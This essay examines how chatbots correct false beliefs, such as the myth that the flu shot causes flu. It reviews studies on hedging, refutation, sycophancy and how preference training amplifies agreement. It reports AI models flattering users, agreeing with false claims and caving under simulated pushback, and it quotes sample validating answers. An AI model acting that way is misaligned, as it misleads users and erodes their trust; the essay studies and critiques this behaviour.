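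Whether readers miss a hedged correction also depends on what they are looking for. Someone who asks directly whether the flu shot causes flu is looking for a yes or a no, and should be less likely to miss the correction than someone looking for search terms.

### The exception among Chinese speakers

Among Chinese speakers, the ratings fell reliably only when the answer affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly, not when it refuted the statement explicitly.

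Culture may explain why the indirect answers worked, but not why plain refutations failed. Researchers often describe Chinese as a language of "high-context" communication, in which people leave more unsaid and expect others to infer it. A reader used to this might take a compliment followed by "however" as a polite way of saying that the statement is wrong. But a reader who can infer disagreement from a hint should also understand "this is incorrect".

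The Chinese speakers also read different statements and answers from the other groups, and were more highly educated on average. With only five statements, one or two unusually clear or confusing answers could have changed the result. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers looked at four kinds of answer in three languages, with about 25 people in each group. A reliable change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differed from each other.

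The result is a good reason not to assume that advice based on English speakers applies everywhere, but it is only weak evidence that developers should praise false statements in Chinese. A larger experiment could show whether the difference is real by using the same statements in every language, with translations of the same answers.

### Tact or doubt

Hedges are ambiguous because people use them both to express uncertainty and to be polite. "You may be mistaken" can mean that the speaker isn't sure, or is sure but doesn't want to be rude.

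In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) studied this ambiguity with 810 adults in France. Participants imagined their doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, separately, from deafness. The two conditions are about equally common in France, but everyone in the final sample considered deafness the worse news. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact.

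| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took "possibly" as tact | 17% | 60% |
| Best-matching probability if taken as tact | 71% | 74% |
| Best-matching probability if taken as doubt | 57% | 55% |

The average meaning of the word therefore depends on how many people take it as tact. If that share is *t*, then for deafness

average meaning = 74*t* + 55(1 − *t*)

which is about 66% when *t* is 0.60, close to the 67% that the researchers observed. Participants who thought the doctor was expressing doubt in both cases gave the two conditions almost the same probability.

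This was a study of bad news about health, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to read "possibly" as tact or as uncertainty. But a correction is also unwelcome news, and much the same could happen when a chatbot tells a user that their belief is "possibly a misconception". Users who expect tact would hear something close to "that's wrong", and the rest would hear that the question is open. We don't know how many users expect tact from a chatbot. Even those who do may not be fully convinced, since people who took the doctor's "possibly" as tact put the probability at only about three in four.

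Speakers contribute to the confusion when they try to be polite. In three experiments reported in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, people chose a phrase from a list to communicate a probability, and those trying to be polite conveyed a different level of risk from those trying to be informative. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes research in which listeners who assumed that a speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted the numbers they attached to the speaker's words.

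### Hedges that accuracy requires

A chatbot should still hedge when it is uncertain. If a user says they had a fever two days after last year's flu shot, the chatbot can't know what caused it, so "It may have been a cold" is an accurate hedge. "The shot may not have given you flu" is inaccurate because it implies that the shot could have, which is impossible. A good answer might refute the myth without qualification, then say that the cause of the fever is unclear and list the likely possibilities.

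The study labels "is contested" as indirect pushback whether or not experts disagree. Most of the exam statements were false, so hedging was rarely warranted, but the question set they came from is known to contain some errors in its answers, so some of the hedges may have been justified.

Polite hedges can also make real uncertainty harder to recognize. Bonnefon and Villejoubert warn that patients may overestimate a risk if they mistake a doctor's real uncertainty for tact. Similarly, a user who has learned that a chatbot says "may" out of politeness could ignore the word when the evidence really is mixed. It helps to say what is uncertain and why, or to give a number where one exists. A user is unlikely to mistake "this year's vaccine may work less well because the virus has changed" for politeness, because the sentence gives a reason for the doubt.

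### Praise before and after criticism

Some of the models' answers started with affirmation, moved to pushback, and ended with affirmation. Managers and teachers call this the feedback sandwich. They often recommend it because they think praise makes criticism easier to accept, but critics say it hides the criticism.

Henley and DiGennaro Reed (2015), in *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?*, tested the order directly. Eight students did simple office tasks, such as folding brochures and stuffing envelopes, in five-minute sessions. Each kind of feedback contained two positive comments and one correction, in a different order. Half the students received it right after a session and the other half just before the next session of the same task. Their working speed changed as follows, compared with their speed before the feedback began:

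| Order | Feedback after the session | Feedback before the next session |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, praise, praise | +3% | −2% |
| Praise, correction, praise | −1% | −9% |
| Praise, praise, correction | −14% | −20% |
| No feedback | −18% | +7% |

Putting the correction first did best of the three orders in both groups. But each column averages only four people, and they varied a lot. One student worked 22% faster with the sandwich and hardly changed with the correction first. The researchers also measured how fast people worked, although the comments were about the quality of their work.

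InnerDrive's *Is it time to abandon the Feedback Sandwich?*, a post by an education company, mentions a study that partly supports the method, and adds that most research has looked at whether students like it. So the feedback research gives at most a weak reason to put the correction first. A better reason is that a reader who skims the opening of a long answer will still see it.

### Texts that say what is wrong

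Research on teaching offers much more evidence about saying outright that a belief is wrong. A refutation text names a common misconception, says it is incorrect, and explains the correct view. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 76 studies covering 10,265 people. Each study compared a refutation text with a text that covered the same scientific content but didn't refute anything.

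Readers of the refutation texts had beliefs that were 0.37 standard deviations more accurate. The difference was almost the same (0.36) in studies that accounted for what people had believed beforehand.

The studies Danielson and colleagues reviewed are useful evidence for chatbots because they compared texts that state the error with texts that cover the same content without stating it. They suggest that stating the error helps more than giving the facts alone, which studies comparing a correction with no correction can't show. The advantage was not significantly smaller for controversial topics such as climate change and vaccination, and the review found no evidence of widespread backfire. The texts that stated the error had no significant effect on attitudes or emotions, but only seven studies measured each.

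Results varied considerably around the average. A new study's result would be expected to fall between −0.53 and 1.26, so some studies may find that refutation has no advantage or even a disadvantage. Danielson's team tested 26 possible explanations, including the reader's age and the length of the text, and none accounted for the variation. The studies also compared refuting an error with not refuting it, so they don't show how much hedging would weaken a refutation.

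### "Wait a minute"

The models differed in how readily they questioned a statement. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The two Qwen models, which pushed back unusually often, used the word "wait" in more than 95% of this reasoning, compared with only 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People often say "wait" when they are about to reconsider something.

The researchers therefore started a model's output with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue, a technique that Myra Cheng and others had proposed. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an opening that signals doubt makes a challenge more likely. The researchers tested this on 500 requests per model and language, using both the English phrase and its translations.

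Both versions could increase pushback against false statements. In English, some models pushed back as often as they did when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. The phrase could also reduce praise, confirmation and hedging, but didn't always eliminate them.

Some of the increase in pushback came with false positives, in which a model challenged a true statement. Even a small rise in false positives can matter, because most of what users say is probably true. Suppose users make 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false. If the phrase raises pushback on the false statements from 65% to 85%, the model challenges 20 more of them. If it also raises pushback on the 900 true statements from 2% to 5%, the model challenges 27 more of those. These rates are invented, but they show why developers need to test the technique on true statements as well as false ones. The researchers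 tested only how the phrase changed the models' answers, so it isn't known whether the new answers would leave readers with more accurate beliefs.

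## What agreement does to a false belief, and why training rewards it

A chatbot that tells users they are right about the flu myth has softened its answer until no correction is left. Agreement can make people more certain of a false belief they already hold, even when they reason well.

### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked what would happen to someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory recommends but doesn't know that the chatbot is choosing evidence to fit what they said.

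Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that the flu shot causes flu, which is odds of 1 to 4. They ask what happened to people who got the shot, and the chatbot describes someone who came down with fever and aches. The user reckons that 40% of such stories would involve this kind of illness if the shot caused flu, and 10% if it didn't. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (40% ÷ 10%)

so one story moves the odds from 1 to 4 to even, or 50%. A second story like it takes the user to 80%, and a third to 94%.

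This reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked the stories at random. But if it picked them to match the user's suspicion, it would have told the same stories whether or not the shot causes flu. The two percentages are then equal, and the user should have stayed at 20%. Every story could be true, since some people fall ill in the days after any injection, but the way the chatbot chose them misleads the user.

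In Batista and Griffiths's model, the chatbot draws its examples as if whatever the user suggested were true. They prove that if users suggest each possibility as often as they think it likely, then

average belief after the example = average belief before it

Each of these users keeps receiving examples that fit their own suggestion, so they gradually become convinced of it, whether it was the vaccine myth or its opposite. None of them has learned anything about vaccines, and as a group they get no closer to the truth. A chatbot that ignored their suggestions and drew examples from the real world would eventually lead them all to the right answer.

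No one in the model defends an identity or looks for flaws in unwelcome evidence. A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples could discount them, but a conversation gives few clues about how it chose them.

### A puzzle about even numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and they guessed and rated again after each. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as "goes up by two".

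| Sequences the AI showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| AI had no instructions about what to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the AI to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

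People who saw sequences that fit their guess clearly became surer of it, including those whose guess was wrong. The evidence about finding the rule is weaker, because the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% wasn't statistically significant. The large gap in how often people found the rule was between the random sequences and the default AI. Random sequences probably ruled out many wrong guesses at once, whereas a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "evenly spaced".

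Most people who saw random numbers didn't find the rule either. The main improvement was that they stopped being sure of a wrong one. The size of the drop in their confidence is somewhat uncertain, because 16% of this group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw sequences that fit their guess. Participants also had no long-held convictions about the number puzzle, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for its strength in ordinary conversations.

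### Agreeing and disagreeing about politics

Steve Rathje and colleagues tested agreement on subjects people do care about. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, described in Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that affirmed their views, some with one that questioned them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

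*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The chatbot that questioned people's views made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Both changes in attitude are small, but the second is the opposite of what worldview backfire predicts, on an issue where Americans have plenty of reason to argue back. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

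The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation by telling some of the chatbots to agree or disagree without presenting any facts. Agreeing chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeing ones only when the chatbots used facts. So the one-sided facts seem to have changed people's attitudes, while validation explained how much they enjoyed the conversation.

Participants also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. The same mistake misleads the careful reasoner in Batista and Griffiths's model. But support for gun control is an attitude, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone came to hold more false beliefs.

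### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. It reports that the models did so 49% more often than people. The figure seems to be in percentage points, because it matches the average for the paper's three sets of prompts.

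On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure was zero because the researchers selected only posts that the forum had judged against the poster. The models endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as lying or faking a signature. Some of these models, including GPT-4o, are no longer current.

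The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

Another experiment, with 804 people, is more useful on softening because it varied agreement and tone separately. Participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Support made them rate themselves about two points more in the right. Tone made no significant difference to that rating or to their willingness to make amends. Using a more neutral tone therefore doesn't seem to remove the effect of agreeing,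 and a friendly reply that disagrees could influence people about as much as a neutral one.

These experiments had no neutral reply, so support may have made people surer, criticism may have made them less sure, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Over three weeks of conversations about personal matters, people who talked to an agreeing AI felt more certain of their views than those who talked to a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. Criticism may therefore account for a good part of the effect Cheng's team found. If so, the main harm of agreement is that people miss the disagreement that would have made them reconsider.

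Both sets of experiments concerned personal conflicts, where people can reasonably differ about who was at fault. Neither tested beliefs about matters of fact, such as whether a dead virus can cause flu.

### How approval becomes agreement

People also prefer agreement. In Cheng's experiments, they rated the supportive replies as better and trusted them more. They were also about 13% more inclined to use the AI again. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three AIs with identical instructions on tone, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one rather than the neutral or challenging one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

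Preference training can turn this liking into a habit of the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training.)

The process starts with people comparing two answers to the same message and choosing the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give every answer a score that predicts those choices:

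chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

If people prefer an answer that agrees with the flu myth to one that corrects it 62% of the time, the agreeing answer ends up with a score about 0.5 higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from how it wrote before. In an idealized version where all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another,

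new odds of agreeing = old odds × *e*^(β × score gap)

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot agreed with the myth in 20% of its answers before this training. With β at 2, the figure becomes about 40%, and with β at 4 about 65%. A mild preference among raters has become the chatbot's usual behavior, although no one asked it to agree with false claims.

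Whether training raises or lowers agreement depends on which answer the raters prefer. If they had preferred the correction by the same margin, training with β at 4 would have cut agreement from 20% to about 3%. A chatbot that almost never agreed with the myth before training would also have little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement when a user suggests a wrong answer to a question. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of false beliefs.

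Shapira's team suggests two reasons why raters might favor agreement. Raters may find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same false belief and so mistake the correction for an error. The second is quite likely for the flu myth, since nearly half of US adults in the survey mentioned at the start didn't know that the shot can't cause flu. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer.

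Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful the answers were. They also found that training models to satisfy these preferences sometimes made answers less truthful, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

One remedy is to subtract points from an answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the raters' preference, but it would only keep agreement at its pre-training rate of 20%, not reduce it. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer endorses a claim only by what it leaves out.

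### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Those ratings come from the person who wrote the message, and Shapira and colleagues would expect the bias to be strongest in that case.

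OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't prove that the buttons caused the problem. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened another reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Still, this is a documented case in which users' approval helped a company choose a version that it soon had to withdraw for agreeing too much.

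### Training a model to be warm

Agreement can also increase when developers train only for a kinder tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's side of 3,667 message pairs from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions about general knowledge, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

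The warm models made more errors than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when users mentioned a false belief and about 12 points when they said they were sad. The researchers trained two of the models on a cold style in the same way, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. So the warmth, rather than the extra training, seems to have caused most of the added errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they had not become less capable in general.

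It isn't clear why this happens. Warmth and agreement may occur together so often in human writing that a model trained on one picks up some of the other. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found something similar when models played characters. In nine of 13 models, more agreeable characters were also more sycophantic, though one of the other four showed a moderate correlation in the opposite direction.

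The version published in *Nature* has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), and later work supports that caution. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested models that were instructed to be warm instead of retrained. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout reduced its accuracy on trivia questions from 73% to 62%, but more selective empathy gave its best score. The same instruction to be warm throughout improved a Llama model's performance in mathematics but halved its accuracy on medical questions. Adjusting the tone did not eliminate sycophancy, however. Even with the best instructions, the two models were sycophantic in 89% and 77% of cases.

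A reply can be warm without agreeing with the user, at least in writing. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, used pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One reply reached the conclusion that the evidence supported, and the other simply agreed with the user. *FIGS* also found that ELEPHANT, an existing test, sometimes labels warm replies as sycophantic even when they criticize the user. High rates of "validation" on ELEPHANT may therefore partly reflect answers that are kind but honest.

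### Accuracy and approval in a recent model

Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with users even if that meant sacrificing accuracy. The default version had no such instructions.

To measure accuracy under pressure, the researchers asked each version questions from a test of common misconceptions, then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong or different answer. Separately, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics.

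| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which people changed their opinion | Discussions after which people were less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Most agreeable | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The 8.7% isn't surprising, since the researchers had told that version to give in. The default version's figure is more worrying, because its errors under pressure don't reflect a lack of knowledge. All four versions scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test in which nobody pushed back. The default version also agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, where a model that ignored those views would average 50%.

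GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and OpenAI has since released newer and larger ones that may perform better. But the results show that the problem persisted more than a year after OpenAI withdrew the 2025 update.

People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by about 0.8 points out of 5 for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. The two supportive versions did not score significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already quite agreeable. Developers may therefore gain little approval by adding flattery, but switching to more independent answers could reduce approval somewhat.

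The study can't show that people prefer wrong answers, because it measured accuracy on factual questions with a simulated user and collected ratings from real people discussing policies that have no correct answer. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it.

### Liking an answer and being corrected by it

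Most of these studies found some evidence that users like answers that agree with them or support them. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments described earlier, people thought more highly of the AI that had misled them. These findings don't show that softer answers correct false beliefs better than plain ones. None of these experiments with users tested that, because none gave people a softer and a plainer correction of the same factual error and then measured what they believed.

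The closest results give the second claim little support. In the political experiments, agreement made attitudes slightly more extreme and disagreement made them slightly less extreme. Naveed and Fain detected no difference between the more and less agreeable versions in how often people changed their opinion, but with about 50 people per version, their study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The approval that agreeable answers earn might still be useful if it kept people listening to later corrections, but these studies didn't test that.

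The accuracy-first version was the most likely to leave people less confident than before. Its odds of doing so were about five times those of the default version, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). Lower confidence on a policy question isn't necessarily an improvement. But people usually have to become less sure of a false belief before they give it up, and they may enjoy an answer less if it makes them less sure.

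## Whether persuasiveness can justify a softened or validating answer

A developer who wants a chatbot to go easy on the flu myth doesn't have to claim that kindness matters more than truth. They can argue that a softer answer leaves users with more accurate beliefs:

1. Plain corrections often harden the false belief.
2. Softer corrections harden it less.
3. Softer corrections still convey the truth.
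4. The aim is for users to end up with more accurate beliefs.

The softer answer would be better if all four premises were true, but plain corrections rarely harden belief. In large experiments, they lowered average belief on nearly every issue, and measurement error can explain most of the individual rises. Softer corrections haven't been shown to harden belief less. Sympathetic and neutral corrections had similar effects, and in *Just the Facts* even announcing a debate didn't detectably weaken the AI's case.

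A chatbot can soften a correction by acknowledging the person's worry and still convey the truth, but hedging often weakens the refutation. Making beliefs more accurate is a reasonable aim, though a health agency may care more about whether people get vaccinated. In the flu-vaccine experiments, people's beliefs and their intention to get vaccinated sometimes moved in different directions.

A defender of softening could make the weaker claim that plain corrections harden belief only occasionally, but badly enough that a softer answer is still better on average.

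### How much hardening it would take

Suppose a correction registers with a share *q* of users and lowers their belief by *m* points, but hardens the belief of a share *b* by *h* points. Then

average improvement = *q* × *m* − *b* × *h*

If *d* stands for a direct correction and *s* for a soft one, and *m* and *h* are the same for both, the soft one does better when

(*b*_d − *b*_s) × *h* > (*q*_d − *q*_s) × *m*

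The left side is the hardening that softness prevents, and the right side is the improvement it gives up.

The experiment with English speakers in *Pushback in a Haystack* gives a rough figure for the right side. Participants rated the false statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation and 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback. If we treat that 18-point gap as the loss in *q* and assume that hardening does as much harm as a successful correction does good (*h* = *m*), softening is justified only if it reduces the share of users who harden by more than 18 percentage points.

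A softened answer can't be more persuasive overall than a plain correction unless the plain correction hardens more than 18% of users in their false belief. In the second of Swire-Thompson's 2022 experiments, only about 14% of corrected people showed a marked rise in belief. Even if all of them had really hardened, the share would still be below 18%.

Hardening might do more damage than a correction does good. Suppose the plain answer hardens 5% of users and the soft one 2%. The condition becomes 3*h* > 18*m*, so hardening has to be more than six times as large as the improvement. If a successful correction lowers belief by 2 points, hardening would have to raise it by more than 12, which is impossible on a 10-point scale.

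The 18-point figure is uncertain, and it comes from academic statements that few people care about. If the loss from softening were only 6 points, hardening would need to be just over twice as large as the improvement, which is possible. But the participants were paid and had an incentive to be attentive, so ordinary users might miss hedged corrections more often. The 46.7% already includes any immediate hardening that the explicit refutations caused, so subtracting hardening again favors the soft answer.

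Courtesy and agreement have very different effects in the formula. If a chatbot adds a kind sentence but still says plainly that the claim is false, *q* should hardly change. The right side is then close to zero, so even a small reduction in hardening would be a gain.

If the chatbot agrees with the myth, *q*_s is zero and the condition becomes

(*b*_d − *b*_s) × *h* > *q*_d × *m*

Since *b*_s can't be negative, this requires *b*_d × *h* > *q*_d × *m*, which means the plain correction raises belief on average. Agreement can therefore leave users with more accurate beliefs than a plain correction only where the correction has a true backfire effect.

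### Four answers about the flu shot

Suppose a user writes that they are skipping the flu shot because it gives people flu, and that they had a fever two days after last year's. A plain and civil answer might be:

> No, a flu shot can't give you flu, because it contains no live virus. In trials, people who got the vaccine had sorer arms than people who got a salt-water shot, but no more fevers. You may have had a cold, since most people get their shot when colds are going around.

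All of this is true, and the one hedge ("may have been") matches what the chatbot can know. The user will probably understand that the claim is false and why, and has another explanation for the fever. The evidence supports each of these parts of the answer, though it doesn't show that the user will get vaccinated.

A second version changes only the opening, to acknowledge the user's reason:

> It's reasonable to wonder about the shot when you had a fever two days later, but it can't give you flu, because it contains no live virus.

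The added remark is also true here. It could be false if the chatbot said it regardless of the user's reasoning, so the chatbot has to examine that reasoning before it can honestly validate it. The user will probably take away the same facts with or without the remark, but may feel less foolish with it.

The closest test is the milk experiment, where the sympathetic reply also said outright that the claim wasn't true. Its results give no reason to expect this version to correct people better or worse than the first.

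Hedging beyond the evidence could look like this:

> That's a fair concern, and people react to vaccines differently. But most experts don't think the flu shot usually causes flu, so it may be worth looking into before you decide.

It is hard to find a false clause in this answer, but "usually" and "most experts" suggest doubt that doesn't exist. A user who already wants to skip the shot could reasonably conclude that the question is open. The evidence is against this version. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites guidelines for teaching materials that recommend clear cues such as "This is incorrect", which this answer lacks.

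Finally, the chatbot could agree:

> You're right to skip it if it gave you flu last year. Plenty of people get sick after the shot, and you know your body best.

Many people do get sick after the shot, as they would after a salt-water injection. This answer will probably make the user more confident in the myth by giving them what looks like new evidence for it. They may also rate the answer highly, but the experiments on agreement give no reason to expect it to make their belief more accurate.

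### Users who would leave

A correction can't work on someone who closes the chat before reading it. But if we ignore hardening, a hedged answer that keeps every user would beat a plain one only if the plain one drove away more than about 39% of users before they read a sentence or two (1 − 28.7 ÷ 46.7, using the figures for English speakers). The real threshold is higher, because some people would have called the statement inaccurate without reading either answer.

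Contradicting people doesn't seem to have driven many of them away in *Just the Facts*. In its second experiment, 5.1% of people assigned to the three-round conversation about their conspiracy theory left before giving a final rating, compared with 2.4% of those who chatted about something else. But only 0.8% left among those who received a single message arguing against their theory, so the length of the conversation may have mattered more. In the first experiment, 2.9% dropped out, with no significant difference between versions, even though one relied on sympathy and stories instead of facts.

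These people were paid to finish and couldn't switch to a more agreeable chatbot, as ordinary users can. The studies of user ratings suggest that some users would switch. The defense is therefore stronger for a company worried about losing customers than for one trying to correct the flu myth in a single answer, since a user who leaves because the refutation annoyed them has already read it.

### Goodwill for later corrections

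A chatbot could also let the flu myth pass today so that the user will listen when it corrects something more important next month. People do this with relatives, and it isn't foolish. It works only if agreeing earns goodwill and that goodwill makes later corrections more effective.

There is some evidence for both steps. In Naveed and Fain's study, people trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In the pooled conspiracy experiments, each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 2.1 points more belief change. If we convert between the scales and assume that trust caused the difference, half a point of trust adds about 1.6 points of belief change per correction. The corrections in the second experiment of *Just the Facts* changed beliefs by about 13 points. Giving up one correction would therefore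 increase total belief change only if the added trust lasted through about eight later ones.

This calculation is very rough. The two studies measured different kinds of trust, and the relationship may not be causal. The calculation also ignores that one later correction could matter far more than the flu myth. But the same reasoning for saving goodwill will favor agreement next month too. And a user who eventually learns that the chatbot went along with a myth may trust it less on everything else.

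A chatbot can also earn goodwill without endorsing the myth, as the doctor in Holford's experiment did by acknowledging the patient's concern.

### Beliefs tied to identity

If the worldview explanation is right, the case for softening should be strongest among people whose beliefs matter most to them. *Just the Facts* looked at this group separately. Among 320 participants who rated their conspiracy theory as very or extremely important to their understanding of the world, belief fell by an average of 8.0 points in the versions that used evidence (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 10.3). In the second experiment, which had a control group, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points in this group and by 14.7 points in other participants. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was in the direction the worldview explanation predicts.

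So identity may make corrections less effective without making them backfire. Even if corrections work on average, they may strengthen a few people's false beliefs, and the most committed believers may not sign up for online studies. But the participants didn't know beforehand that the study was about conspiracy theories, and relatively few left when they found out.

If the problem is that the correction is weaker, hedging would make it worse by weakening the correction further. The identity defense gives a better reason to avoid insults and to separate the factual point from the user's politics or values where the two are separate. A chatbot doesn't need to ask someone who distrusts drug companies to trust them when it explains that the flu shot can't cause flu.

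### Users in crisis or with delusions

The case for changing the answer is strongest when a false belief is part of a mental health problem. Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't yield to contrary evidence, so we have little reason to expect a plain correction to work as it does in a survey of the general public. Clinicians generally advise against both arguing with a delusion head-on and playing along with it. The correction experiments described earlier weren't designed for these users, so we can't infer from the results what to say to them.

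OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, takes a similar position. The assistant should affirm the user's emotional experience "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. In one example, a user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. In the recommended response, the assistant says that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking, but it never says outright that the belief is false.

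If the same user is distressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI considers that exploratory response inadequate. It recommends expressing sympathy, explaining that stress can cause such experiences, and suggesting that the user talk to a clinician or someone they trust. In both cases, OpenAI treats agreeing with the user's belief as a violation.

This is an exception to the advice to refute a false belief explicitly, but it doesn't justify validating the claim, and it shouldn't extend to ordinary mistakes. So many people believe the flu myth that treating them all as fragile would be condescending and ineffective.

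A crisis can also be a reason to delay a correction. If someone mentions the flu myth in a message about wanting to die, the chatbot should deal with the danger first and can correct the myth later. Delaying the correction doesn't give the user a false impression about vaccines.

### Misleading people for their own good

Misleading answers would be objectionable even if they produced better results. A user who asks about the flu shot wants to judge the matter for themselves, and a plain answer gives them reasons they can examine. A chatbot that implies more doubt than there is, because it predicts that the user will take this better, influences them in a way they can't examine and decides for them what they should be allowed to understand.

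One way to tell courtesy from this kind of influence is to imagine the chatbot disclosing what it is doing. It could harmlessly say, "I mentioned your fever first because I wanted you to know I'd taken it seriously." But if it admitted, "I suggested that experts disagree because I thought you'd handle that better than the truth," most people would be offended and the strategy would stop working.

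The number of users makes the objection more serious. A doctor who softens the truth does so with one patient they know, and the next doctor may speak plainly. A developer's policy can apply to millions of people, most of whom don't know it exists. If a million users mentioned the flu myth and hedging reduced the share who recognized it as false by 18 percentage points, that would be 180,000 fewer people. The developer would also have made that choice for all of them without their agreement.

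Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says honesty matters for Claude partly because it is central to human ethics, but also because of Claude's position and influence on society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

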